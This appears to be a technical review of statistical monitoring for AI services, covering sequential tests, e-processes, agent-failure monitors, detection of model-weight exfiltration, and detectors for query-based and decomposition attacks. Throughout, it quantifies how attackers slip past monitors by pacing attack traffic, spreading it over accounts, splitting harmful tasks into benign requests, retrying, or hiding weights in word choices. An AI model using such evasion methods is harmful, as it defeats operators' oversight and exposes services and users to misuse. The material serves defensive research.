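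No method has the shortest delay for every possible starting time, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains. Gary Lorden therefore proposed in 1971 comparing methods that meet a minimum average time to a false alarm by their worst-case average delay. He showed that, if the guess is correct, CUSUM approaches the optimum by this standard as false alarms become rarer. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal, with a slight modification to the formula that Xie and colleagues describe.

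Even if the average number of inputs before a false alarm is high, many false alarms can come early. A rule that flagged half of harmless customers immediately, and waited twice as long for the rest, would have about the same average as a rule that treated everyone alike. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, studies a stronger guarantee, that the probability of a false alarm within the first t inputs is at most t divided by the guaranteed average. CUSUM has this property when it uses the likelihood ratio. At b = 11.51, a new customer's chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 inputs is at most 1%.

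### A false alarm guarantee with no time limit

Some operators may want to limit the chance that a harmless customer ever sets off the alarm, however long they stay. They can do this with an *e-process*, a measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value, if there is no attack, is at most 1 at any stopping time. A stopping time is any rule for when to stop that uses only the data seen so far, such as "stop when the evidence looks strong".

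Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain the idea through gambling. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each input at odds that would be fair if there were no attack. In the running example, a flag multiplies the gambler's money by 5 and an unflagged input multiplies it by 0.9596. Without an attack the average multiplier is

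0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.9596 = 1,

so the gambler cannot expect to profit. The gambler's money is exactly the likelihood ratio in Wald's test, and a large fortune is evidence that the odds were wrong.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a gambler is unlikely ever to become rich. *Ville's inequality* states that, without an attack,

P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

If the gambler starts with $1 and quits on reaching $1,000, the chance of getting there is at most 1 in 1,000, because at fair odds the gambler's expected money can't exceed the original $1. An alarm set at a likelihood ratio of 1,000 therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of ever sounding falsely, even if the operator checks after every input for years. In the example, the actual chance is about 0.06%, because the ratio usually jumps past 1,000 instead of landing on it.

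With 10,000 harmless customers, this limits the expected false alarms to ten over the customers' entire history. A fixed window with a 0.1% false alarm rate would allow ten every time all the customers filled a window.

The guarantee makes the alarm somewhat less sensitive. In the simulated pupil study, e-processes designed for a 5% false positive limit had actual rates of about 2%. They detected a real difference in 89% to 95% of simulations, depending on their settings. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* describes some loss of power compared with a single fixed test as a general consequence of unrestricted monitoring. An e-process that starts when an account opens is also slow to detect an attack that begins much later, because its evidence has been shrinking until then. Restarting it, as CUSUM in effect does, speeds up detection but removes the lifetime guarantee.

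### Attacks weaker than the test expects

All the calculations so far assume that the operator knows the flag rate during an attack. If the true flag rate is r, the score in the running example changes on average by

1.61r − 0.041(1 − r)

per input. This is zero when r is about 2.5%. Below that rate the score drifts down, even though flags are arriving up to two and a half times as often as they should. An attacker whose inputs make up 1% of the traffic produces a flag rate of 1.79%. Wald's score, running without a lower threshold, would then have only about a 5% chance of ever reaching 6.91. More data would not help, because the test compares "1%" with "5%", and a rate of 1.79% fits the first better.

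CUSUM eventually detects such an attack, because the score can climb again after every return to zero. But at the same threshold, detection would take about 3,200 inputs on average, compared with about 160 for the attack that the operator expected.

Lowering p makes the test more sensitive to weak attacks but slower to detect strong ones. It is better to run several e-processes, each tuned to a different flag rate, and average them. An average of e-processes is also an e-process, so Ville's inequality still applies as long as the operator fixes the weights before seeing the data. In the gambling story, averaging corresponds to dividing the initial $1 among several strategies.

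Suppose the operator takes the equally weighted average of three tests, tuned to flag rates of 2%, 5% and 20%. The average is sure to have reached 1,000 once any one test reaches 3,000, which raises the threshold on that test's score by ln 3 = 1.10. For an attack with a 5% flag rate, this adds at most about 27 inputs to the delay. But the average also detects an attack with a 1.79% flag rate after roughly 3,300 inputs, because the score of the test tuned to 2% drifts upward at that rate.

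Three tests can still miss a small rise, because the statistic for the test tuned to 2% tends to fall when the flag rate is below about 1.4%. Averaging continuously over all rates above 1% closes this gap. *A nonparametric sequential test for online randomized experiments* (2016) gives the general formula, which replaces the numerator of the likelihood ratio with a weighted average of the likelihoods for every possible attack strength. Such a test will eventually detect any sustained rise in the flag rate, but the attacker may succeed before it detects a very small one.

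### Which guarantees are exact

Ville's inequality, Wald's limit on false alarms and CUSUM's minimum average time to a false alarm are theorems that hold for any amount of data. But in the running example, they assume that each harmless input has at most a 1% chance of being flagged, whatever came before it. Clusters of harmless flags break this assumption. Wald's limit on missed attacks assumes that the attack's flag rate is at least 5%.

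When monitoring never stops, even a small error in the estimated share of harmless inputs that get flagged can greatly change the risk of a false alarm. If the true rate is 1.5%, the chance that the example alarm ever sounds falsely rises from about 0.06% to 1.3%. At 2% it is about 14%, and above the break-even point of 2.5% a false alarm is eventually certain. The operator has to estimate the rate from recorded traffic, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is. Three recent systems for language models handle this problem in different ways.

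### E-valuator: stopping AI agents that are going wrong

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) monitors AI agents for failure rather than attacks. A second model, the verifier, scores each step of an agent's work. E-valuator estimates how much more probable the scores so far would be in a run that ends in a wrong answer than in one that ends in a right answer. A false alarm stops a run that would have succeeded.

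If the researchers knew this ratio exactly, it would be an e-process and they could sound the alarm when it reached 1/α. Because they have to estimate it from past runs, they also choose the threshold from data. They record the highest value that the estimated ratio reaches in each of a separate set of successful calibration runs, and set the threshold so that few successful runs would exceed it. The false alarm rate is then within the limit with a probability that the user chooses. This guarantee holds even if the estimate of the ratio is poor, but it requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs.

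On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the methods gave these results with a false alarm limit of 40%:

| Method | False alarm rate | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier scores | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier scores, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Without the accumulated evidence, the monitor caught fewer than half as many failing runs, and without the calibrated threshold, it exceeded the limit. On the MATH dataset of mathematics problems, with a limit of 30%, E-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives.

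A limit of 30% or 40% may be tolerable for restarting an agent but is far too high for suspending customers. A stricter limit needs much more data. A limit of 0.1% would require more than 10,000 successful runs, according to the paper's formula for the minimum size of the calibration set and its usual way of dividing the error allowance. With fewer runs, the method sets the threshold to infinity and never sounds the alarm.

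### A single calibrated threshold as a rival

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (July 2026), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues asked whether accumulating evidence is worthwhile. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a verifier's safety score falls below a single threshold. They choose the threshold from labelled examples to keep the false alarm rate over the whole sequence within a limit, which accounts for the repeated checks.

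A comparison of the simple monitor with E-valuator used mathematics solutions by two models, one that solved 90% of the problems and another that solved 26%, and two datasets of harmful exchanges. The simple monitor caught about as many wrong solutions as E-valuator but caught them earlier, after about half of the solution. Each method did better on one of the two harmful-content datasets. With Ville's threshold of 1/α, E-valuator exceeded its false alarm limit on the weaker mathematics model, at limits of both 5% and 10%. One would expect this failure when the method uses an estimated ratio instead of the true one.

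We can probably infer little from this result about attacks made up of many weakly suspicious inputs. One wrong step can ruin a solution, and one harmful reply can make a conversation unsafe, so a single low score may be enough evidence to raise an alarm. But if a detector flags 1% of harmless inputs, raising an alarm at the first flag would be useless.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. On mathematics problems, with a false alarm limit of about 30%, monitors that used a purpose-built verifier caught over 90% of wrong solutions. They caught around half when they used the model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation.

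Schirmer and colleagues also calibrated their threshold to limit missed detections instead of false alarms. They write that E-valuator can't do this, but Sadhuka and colleagues say it could if the two hypotheses were swapped. With either method, the guarantee would require examples of unsafe sequences and would cover new attacks only if they resembled those examples.

### Detecting the theft of model weights

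Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, apply an e-process to an actual attack. Someone who has compromised a server that runs a language model could smuggle out the model's weights (the numbers that define it) by hiding them in the word choices of ordinary responses. To detect this, a trusted server repeats each request with the same random seed and checks whether its tokens (short pieces of text) match those in the original response.

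Harmless differences in computer arithmetic also cause mismatches. Depending on the model, between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one, so flagging every response with a mismatch would make an attack hard to detect. But most honest mismatches occur where two tokens are almost tied. The detector therefore uses seven definitions of a suspicious response, each requiring a mismatch at a wider gap between the two leading tokens than the last. It runs one e-process for each definition and averages the seven. Each e-process uses earlier responses to set the size of its next bet, so the operator doesn't have to specify the strength of the attack.

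The researchers estimated the honest flag rates from 125 calibration responses per model and used cautious upper limits instead of the observed rates. The alarm sounds when the average reaches 200, and by Ville's inequality the chance of a false alarm is then at most 0.5%. Allowing another 0.5% for the chance that an estimated limit is too low brings the total to at most 1%, however long monitoring continues. This guarantee holds only if the calibration responses came from an honest server and the mix of prompts, the model and the hardware stay the same.

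The researchers tested four models on 1,000 streams of 250 responses each. When the attacker did not know the random seed, the alarm sounded in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. No honest stream set it off. For comparison, they took an existing per-token classifier and added a rule that sounds the alarm at the first token classified as dangerous. This combination missed the attack entirely and raised a false alarm in every honest stream. The classifier's designers had not specified how to combine its results over time, so the failure is due as much to the added rule as to the classifier.

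Attackers who knew the seed could hide among the near-ties, but how well this worked varied widely between models. On Qwen3-32B, the alarm sounded in every stream when the attacker leaked 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 responses. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never sounded, even at 0.030 bits per token, because that model's honest mismatches were more common at wide gaps, which made the attacker's mismatches harder to detect.

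The absence of false alarms in 1,000 streams is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers built all the streams for each model by resampling the same 250 honest responses. The 1% limit therefore depends mainly on the mathematics and the calibration assumptions. The missed attacks leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues think that limiting attackers to such rates could considerably slow the theft of a whole model, but would not protect a small secret such as a password.

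## Attacks spread over time or over many accounts

Every alarm described so far lets some attack traffic through, because it has to allow for chance variation in the number of harmless inputs flagged. An attacker can exploit this by sending attack inputs slowly or dividing them among accounts. The number that get through depends mostly on which inputs the operator counts together.

### How much attack traffic a counter lets through

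Suppose the operator sets the alarm threshold z standard deviations above the average count of a clean window, which is z√(nf(1 − f)) flags above it. An attack of k inputs raises the average count by k(h − f). When the two are equal, the attack has about an even chance of passing:

k = z√(nf(1 − f)) / (h − f).

For a false alarm rate of 0.1% per window, z is about 3.1. The detector determines f and h, so the size of the tolerated attack grows with the square root of the window length. The table gives more exact values for the running example, a detector with a 1% false positive rate and an 80% hit rate.

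| Inputs in the window | Alarm threshold | Attack inputs with an even chance of passing | Attack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 133 | 41 | 0.41% |
| 100,000 | 1,100 | 126 | 0.13% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,310 | 392 | 0.04% |

A longer window can therefore detect a much smaller attack share, but it lets more attack inputs through. Someone who needs 300 answers from a model could probably get them within a window of a million inputs, even though the alarm would detect an attack share of one in a thousand.

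An earlier form of this argument comes from steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking files. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2007), Ker imagined a criminal who hides data among the pictures on a hard disk and a "warden" who tests every picture with an imperfect detector. The warden's simplest strategy is to count positive readings, which about half of innocent pictures produce by chance. Against this strategy, the amount of data the criminal can safely hide grows only with the square root of the number of pictures.

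Ker also found that the criminal's best strategy against a simple count is to fill a few pictures to capacity with data and leave the rest alone, because a strongly positive reading counts no more than a weakly positive one. A plain flag counter has the same weakness, which is another reason to weigh flags by severity. If the warden averages the readings instead of counting them, it makes no difference how the criminal distributes the data.

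Ker tested the theory on 14,000 photographs. When the message used 0.1% of the total capacity, combining the readings was useless for 100 pictures and unreliable for 1,000, but reliability improved quickly beyond that. On some other kinds of picture, the detector's readings were too high by an average of about 0.5% of a picture's capacity. This error hardly matters for a single picture, but over a large collection it gives the warden many false positives, because it looks exactly like a small message hidden in every picture.

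The equivalent error for an AI service is a slightly wrong estimate of the false positive rate. In a window of a million inputs, the threshold of 10,310 is only 3.1% above the expected count. If the true false positive rate were 1.031% instead of 1%, about half of all clean windows would set off the alarm. An operator who knows only that the rate is between 1% and 1.1% has to set the threshold for 1.1%. If the rate is really 1%, about 1,700 attack inputs then have an even chance of avoiding the alarm, instead of 392. Most of that number grows in proportion to the window length, so the square-root law holds only if the operator knows the harmless flag rate precisely enough.

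### Spreading an attack over time

Splitting the traffic into many short windows lets the attacker send a few attack inputs in each one with little risk of detection. If a stream of a million inputs is split into 1,000 windows, limiting the chance of any false alarm across the whole stream to 0.1% requires a threshold of 29 flags per window. An attacker who sends five attack inputs per window, or 5,000 in total, has about a 95% chance of never setting off the alarm. A single window of a million inputs would almost certainly detect this attack, but even if the alarm sounded as soon as the count reached the threshold of 10,310 flags, about 3,700 attack inputs would already have gone through.

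The averaged sequential tests described earlier do much better. One such test takes the equal average of eight likelihood ratio tests, each tuned to a different flag rate between 1.2% and 20%, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 1,000. If the test and the attack start together, it detects the same attack after roughly 13,000 inputs, about 65 of them from the attack.

Such a test still has an allowance of square-root size. If a stream of n inputs contains x more flags than expected, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting attack strength is roughly x²/(2nf(1 − f)). The alarm sounds at ln(1000) = 6.91, so the largest excess that raises no alarm is about

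x = √(2 ln(1000) × nf(1 − f)).

For 10,000 inputs, this gives 37 flags above the expected 100. The exact binomial likelihood gives 39, since 139 flags produce a score of 6.85 and 140 produce 7.19. An average can't exceed its largest member, so no averaged test would raise an alarm at 139 flags either. Averaging the eight tests above increases the allowance slightly, to 44 flags, or about 56 attack inputs.

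In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) proves that an averaged test limits excess flags to the order of the square root of the stream's length, up to logarithmic factors, while a test tuned to one attack strength can allow an excess proportional to the length. For example, the test tuned to a 5% flag rate would usually miss an attack that raises the rate from 1% to 2%, adding 10,000 flags per million inputs.

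CUSUM has no fixed window, so its allowance depends on how rarely the operator wants false alarms. The usual theory assumes that the attack's strength stays fixed as the operator makes false alarms rarer. The detection delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) instead considers an attacker who knows the operator's limit on false alarms and weakens the attack accordingly. This attacker can make the delay the same order of magnitude as the time between false alarms. The alarm is then of little use, because it sounds about as often without an attack as with one.

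A weaker attack also does less damage per input. Ramtin and colleagues calculate the total damage before detection by multiplying the damage per input by the detection delay. If damage is proportional to the shift in the average, as it is when each attack input does equal harm, the largest possible total grows with the square root of the time between false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a signal that changes continuously. According to its abstract, damage is greatest when the shift is inversely proportional to that square root.

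For the running example, with one false alarm per 1.5 million inputs, their formulas imply that an attack that raises the flag rate to 5% gets about 12 attack inputs through before CUSUM detects it. The attacker does best by sending one attack input for every 3,000 or so harmless ones, which gets about 120 through on average. This assumes CUSUM is tuned to exactly that attack, so a real attacker might do better.

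| Average inputs between false alarms | Attack inputs before detection, 5% flag rate | Attack inputs before detection, best pace for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 12 | 120 |
| 150 million | 18 | 1,200 |

Evading the alarm this way takes the attacker much longer. In the first row, getting ten times as many attack inputs through takes about 350,000 inputs instead of 235, which is nearly a year on an account that sends 1,000 inputs a day. An alarm that a patient attacker can evade may still be worth having if the attacker needs results within a week.

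### Spreading an attack over accounts

An attacker who can't wait can use more accounts. If the operator counts suspicious inputs separately for each account, the number of attack inputs that can go undetected grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If the operator combines the counts from all the attacker's accounts, it grows only with the square root of the number of accounts.

Ramtin, Nain and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental scaling laws of covert DDoS attacks*, proved a square-root law of this kind for botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices that flood a target with traffic. In their model, an internet provider examines the combined traffic from all the homes. The attacker can limit the attack traffic by using only some of the hijacked homes or by sending less from each. Either way, the total traffic that can go undetected grows with the square root of the number of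 homes, so each home's average contribution must shrink as the botnet grows. If the total grows faster than that, a simple threshold on average traffic will eventually detect the attack.

The researchers tested this on two months of traffic from more than 5,000 home routers, adding simulated attack traffic modelled on a real botnet's code. With the false alarm rate at 1%, the shift from nearly certain detection to nearly certain evasion happened close to the predicted point, and it became sharper as the number of homes increased. With a detector built with knowledge of what attack traffic looked like, the pattern was already clear at around 1,000 homes.

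Suppose an AI service has 10,000 accounts, each of which sends 1,000 inputs a day. An attacker controls 200 of them and sends five attack inputs from each, 1,000 in total. Controlling 200 accounts is realistic, since Anthropic has reported hundreds of coordinated accounts in a single campaign. The table shows how far the attack raises the flag count, in standard deviations of a clean count. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.01 between harmless flags on the same account.

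| Accounts counted together | Expected flags without an attack | Extra flags from the attack | Rise if flags are independent | Rise if flags cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attacking account | 10 | 4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| All 10,000 accounts | 100,000 | 790 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| The 200 attacking accounts | 2,000 | 790 | 18 | 5 |

Counting per account, with a threshold of 22 and independent flags, detects only about three of the 200 attacking accounts (1.5%). The 9,800 harmless accounts produce about six false alarms on the same day. The operator would probably see at least one genuine alarm, but would have no reason to think it was part of a larger attack. Suspending all nine accounts that triggered alarms would stop 15 of the 1,000 attack inputs.

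Pooling all 10,000 accounts gives about a 28% chance of detection at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If flags cluster, the chance of detection falls to about 1%. Even without clustering, 28% is optimistic, because the attack raises the overall flag rate only from 1% to 1.008%, and ordinary changes in what customers ask about could easily have a larger effect.

Pooling only the 200 attacking accounts makes detection practically certain if flags are independent, and about 98% likely if they cluster. Linking only about six accounts gives an even chance of detection with independent flags, but about 80 are needed with clustered ones. If the operator counts each account separately, the 200 accounts could send about 2,900 attack inputs in total, and each account would still have an even chance of passing. Counting them together reduces that total to about 180.

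The links do not have to be perfect. If the operator wrongly included 800 harmless accounts with the 200 attacking ones, the rise would still be about 8 standard deviations, assuming flags are independent. Adding an account to the group helps, on average, if the chance that it belongs to the attack is more than half the group's current share of attacking accounts. A loose group like this is good enough to detect an attack, but suspending everyone in it would punish 800 harmless customers.

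The operator has to choose the group by something other than flags, such as payment details or the timing of requests. Even with no attacker, the 200 accounts with the most flags would have about 1,700 more flags than expected, more than twice as many as the attack produces. An operator who tests many possible groups also needs a higher threshold for each one, just as when testing many windows.

The attacker in this example also needs to send 995 harmless inputs a day on each account to hide the five attack inputs. New accounts without these harmless inputs would be much easier to detect. If an account's first five inputs were the attack inputs, all five would be flagged about a third of the time, and those five flags would be enough to trigger Wald's test. An attacker who took over accounts that real customers already use would not need to send the harmless inputs, because the customers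 would already be sending them.

### When nobody can tell whose answers end up together

All these calculations rely on the detector flagging attack inputs more often than harmless ones. It doesn't do so for decomposition attacks, which split a harmful task into requests that ordinary users also make. The harm from these attacks depends on which answers the same person receives.

Sun and colleagues distinguish *linkable groups* from *access coalitions*. A linkable group contains the requests that the service can connect, for example because they come from one account or share a timing pattern. An access coalition is a party that can combine all the answers it receives. The harm depends on the coalition, but the service sees only the groups. One coalition may use many groups that the service can't connect, and one group may contain requests from several unrelated people, such as colleagues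 who share an account.

A record of requests is not enough to identify which accounts are working together. Suppose a harmful task needs answers A, B and C, and three apparently unconnected accounts each ask for one of them. The accounts could belong to one attacker or to three strangers, and the requests, accounts, order and timing would be the same either way. Any rule that uses only this record, with the same random choices, will therefore make the same decisions in both cases. If it allows all three requests, the task is completed if one attacker owns the accounts, but not if they belong to strangers.

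The same argument covers anything the service computes from the requests, including classifier scores, summaries and the model's own draft answers, since these would also be identical. A more capable monitor could better identify what each answer provides, but it still could not determine who receives it. A service can still guess that accounts with similar timing and wording belong together, and it may well be right, but this assumes that attackers leave such traces and strangers do not.

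### When harmless users make defence possible

A service can stop a decomposition attack without identifying the attacker by blocking one necessary piece of each harmful task. This also blocks everyone else who wants that piece. Sun and colleagues worked out the best possible trade-off for an attacker who follows a fixed plan and doesn't retry, when nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's requests from harmless ones:

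attack success = 1 − B/D,

where B is the expected number of harmless requests that the service wrongly blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. In their data, D was 1,998 out of 11,393 harmless requests, or 17.5%. Under a limit of 1%, the formula leaves the attacker with a success rate of about 94%, even if the service recognizes every piece perfectly.

The trade-off improves if the service can recognize harmless users. Suppose most people who want a certain piece of code work for companies that request it repeatedly from established accounts, while the attacker uses new ones. The service can then allow the established accounts and block the new ones. In the most favourable arrangement the researchers tested, this stopped every attack while blocking about 0.8% of the harmless requests. When every harmless user also came from a new account, the service blocked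 the full 17.5% of harmless requests.

Real traffic probably falls in between. In simulations of 800 random ways of grouping the harmless requests, with wrongful blocks limited to 1%, the attacker's median success rate was 80%, and the middle 90% of results ranged from 36% to 91%. A service that attracts many new users with similar needs would be close to the difficult end. These figures all assume perfect recognition of what each request provides, so they show the best this kind of blocking rule could do.

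### A test of ten policies

The researchers also tested working systems, using 91 harmful programming tasks that ran only in an isolated environment. Commercial models refused the tasks when asked directly, and the attacker's own model could not complete them alone, but each task could be split into pieces that a service would provide. The tasks needed 365 pieces in total, for which the researchers collected the 11,393 harmless requests. They used automated tests to check that the answers provided the same functionality.

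The researchers rotated the roles so that a system couldn't succeed by recognizing the wording of the attack. Each of the matched requests for a piece took a turn as the attacker's request, while the others stood for requests from ordinary users. The rotation changed only where the answers went and left the visible record the same.

A policy was allowed to wrongly block at most 1% of the matched harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. These limits are not especially strict, since a service with a million unrelated requests a day could block 5,000 of them and still comply. The researchers set each system's cut-off on separate data, so some systems went over a limit in the final test. The table gives the results for one attempt per piece.

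| Policy | Attack success | Matched harmless requests blocked | Unrelated requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 100% | 0% | 0.50% |
| TwinGate, which looks up similar past requests | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clusters of similar requests, judged by a model | 100% | 0% | 0% |
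| Running summary, judged by a model | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Past requests and task descriptions, judged by a model | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% |
| List of capabilities requested, judged by a model | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Perfect record of pieces across all users | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |

Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded a limit. The largest reduction in attack success within both limits was only 2.4 percentage points. The researchers gave the last policy information that no real service has: exactly which piece each request provided. It stopped every attack, but only by blocking more than a fifth of the matched harmless requests.

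Even with the same perfect record, the results depended heavily on the choice of group. When the researchers kept a separate record for each visible group, attackers with new identities always succeeded and no harmless request was blocked. With a record for each true coalition, a policy could have stopped every attack without blocking anyone else, by refusing only the request that would complete a task.

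Poor recognition does not explain the failures, because the scores of five of the eight working systems did well at separating requests for the relevant pieces from unrelated traffic. But every policy that stayed within the limits and blocked any matched requests blocked the attacker's and the harmless ones at about the same rate, within statistical uncertainty.

The exact percentages are weaker evidence about real services than the proof is. The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers constructed the harmless requests because no public data shows who combines answers from different accounts. The four policies that relied on a model's judgment all used a small model with 2 billion parameters, so a stronger model might recognize harmful combinations better. Defence was also easier when there were fewer matched harmless requests. On tasks unlike those used to develop the defences, with only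 one matched harmless request for each attack request, the running summary reduced attack success to about 40% within the limits.

Retrying removed most such gains. In one favourable setting, the word-pattern classifier held attack success to about 9% on the first attempt, but one retry raised it to 99%. With many matched harmless requests and unfamiliar tasks, every policy within the limits allowed at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and 100% after two attempts. In the theory, attack success approaches certainty as retries increase, at any fixed low rate of wrongful blocks. An operator therefore can't rely on a defence tested only against a single attempt.

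### Making accounts easier to link or answers harder to combine

Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs information from outside the request record, or some control over what people can do with the answers. Their suggestions include

- stronger evidence of who is behind an account, from reliable identity links, reputation or payment;
- rate limits and other costs that make new identities expensive;
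- credentials that protect privacy;
- evidence of where answers go or what people use them for;
- limits on capabilities, such as special authorization, restricted tools or running code only inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that the service controls.

The suggestions at the top of the list would also help against the attacker with 200 accounts in the earlier example. If each new account cost $20, the attacker would have to spend $4,000 to send 1,000 attack inputs at five per account. That might deter an individual but probably not a company or a government. The charge would also exclude some legitimate users, and identity checks would exclude people without the right documents.

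Stronger identification also reduces customers' privacy. To link accounts reliably, a service has to collect and keep more information about who its customers are, and the great majority of them never attack anything. Credentials that let people prove they hold only one account without revealing their names could limit this loss of privacy, but an attacker could still buy or borrow other people's credentials.

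Restricting capabilities avoids some of the identification problem. If answers can't leave the service's control, the service doesn't need to know which users' answers are combined. But code that a programmer can run only in the service's sandbox is less useful than code the programmer can take away. Special authorization works better for a few dangerous capabilities than for ordinary code, because thousands of harmless users may need ordinary code without being able to show in advance that they should have access.

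## Experiments on counting near-duplicate queries to image classifiers

Query-based attacks on image classifiers are easier to recognize than decomposition attacks, because each attack sends the service hundreds or thousands of nearly identical pictures. Since 2019, researchers have built detectors that look for this repetition and have tested them against real attack programs. These experiments provide measured rather than assumed hit rates and false positive rates.

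### Why the queries look alike

An attacker with a copy of the classifier could calculate which small change to a picture would do most to fool it. An attacker who sees only the classifier's answers has to estimate the direction of that change by comparing the answers to many slightly different versions of the picture. The attacker then changes the picture slightly in that direction and repeats the process. Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that one widely used attack uses about 96% of its queries for these estimates.

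An attacker's queries have to be close together, because the attacker wants to know the effect of small changes and the finished picture has to stay close to the original. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) measured this closeness on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs. They found that consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than two photographs picked at random.

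### Fifty near neighbours and a cancelled account

Chen and colleagues' 2019 detector keeps a separate record of each customer's images. For each new image, it finds the 50 most similar images in that customer's record and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the image and the service cancels the account. A single flag is therefore an alarm in this system, but each decision uses 51 images, the new one and the 50 most similar to it.

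Comparing pictures pixel by pixel would work badly, since a slight rotation changes almost every pixel. The researchers instead trained a neural network, the similarity encoder, to turn each picture into a list of 256 numbers, and they measure distance between the lists. Training minimizes

‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²),

where e₁ and e₂ are the lists for a picture and an altered copy of it, and e₃ and e₄ are the lists for two different pictures. The first term pulls copies together. The second pushes different pictures apart until they are a distance m from each other, after which it has no effect. Storing the lists also takes less space than storing customers' pictures.

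Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, if they arrived in random order. That amounts to 50 flagged images, and a customer loses their account after a single flag, so the researchers acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. They chose 50 neighbours as a compromise. Using more neighbours allows a looser threshold at the same false positive rate, but the benefit levels off at about 50, and the detector can't flag anything until the record holds as many images as there are neighbours.

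The table shows the results of attacks against the detector. The fourth column is the maximum possible number of detections, which is the number of queries divided by 51. This is because the detector needs 50 earlier images before it can flag one, and it clears its record after each detection.

| Attack | Average queries | Detections | Most possible | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, which estimates directions | 325,200 | 6,377 | 6,376 | 100% |
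| Boundary Attack, which follows the border between two classes | 14,720 | 288 | 288 | 100% |
| NES, most successful adapted version | 13,400 | 97 | 262 | 76% |
| Boundary Attack, most successful adapted version | 34,200 | 240 | 670 | 61% |
| Adapted attack aiming for the likeliest wrong answer | 8,192 | 82 | 160 | 14% |

The detector caught the two unmodified attacks at almost every opportunity (the extra detection in the first row comes from rounded averages). Both attacks still succeeded every time, because the experiment let the attacker continue after each detection. Chen and colleagues therefore measure the defence's success by the number of accounts an attacker loses. They assume that each account requires something, such as a fee or a valid phone number, and that the defence works if the accounts an attack needs are worth more than the attack itself.

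The researchers also tried attacks adapted to evade the detector. Most averaged more than a hundred detections per successful attack, and the two lowest averages were 97 and 82. The adapted versions in the table avoided roughly half to two thirds of the possible detections.

For most of the attacks, the number of lost accounts depends mainly on how many queries the attack needs, because each account can make about 50 attack queries before it is flagged. An attacker who stopped at 50 on every account would never trigger a flag, and the 14,720 queries of the Boundary Attack would then take 295 accounts, about as many as the attacker would otherwise lose. The defence therefore gets weaker as attacks need fewer queries. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, measured an attack that needs only 167 queries on average on CIFAR-10, which allows at most three detections.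 That attack accepts any wrong answer, which is an easier goal than the specific wrong answer required in the first four rows.

A patient attacker could keep using a single account by waiting for old images to drop out of the record. If images are kept for 100 hours, Chen and colleagues calculate that an attack with 97 detections would take more than a year, even if the attacker always knew when the next query would trigger a flag. By the same calculation, an attack with three detections would take less than two weeks.

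The detector offers no protection against an attacker who will accept any misclassified picture. The classifier in these tests misclassified about 8% of ordinary pictures, so an attacker would usually need to submit only about 13 to find one it gets wrong.

### One record for all accounts

Blacklight, the detector that Li and colleagues introduced in 2020, addresses account switching by comparing each image with those from every account. It works in four steps:

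1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. It slides a window of 20 or 50 neighbouring values along the picture and turns the contents of each window into a hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same contents.
3. It keeps 50 of the hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
4. It flags the picture if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint.

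Every hash includes a secret number, so attackers can't compute a picture's fingerprint. The number of hashes two pictures share roughly follows a binomial distribution. They share about 40 if 80% of their windows match, and about 10 if 20% match. A threshold of 25 separates these two cases almost perfectly, but pictures with about half their windows in common may fall on either side of it.

Blacklight detected every attack in tests with five attacks and four image collections. It first flagged four of the attacks after an average of 2 to 7 queries, and the Boundary Attack after 19 to 48. It flagged at least 95% of the queries from those four attacks, and between 62% and 95% from the Boundary Attack. The service refuses to answer flagged queries instead of cancelling accounts, so the attacker doesn't get those answers, and a harmless customer flagged by mistake loses only one. No attack succeeded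 within 100,000 queries. Blacklight clears its record periodically, so an attacker could wait for the next reset after every refusal, but with daily resets even the fastest attack would have taken about three years.

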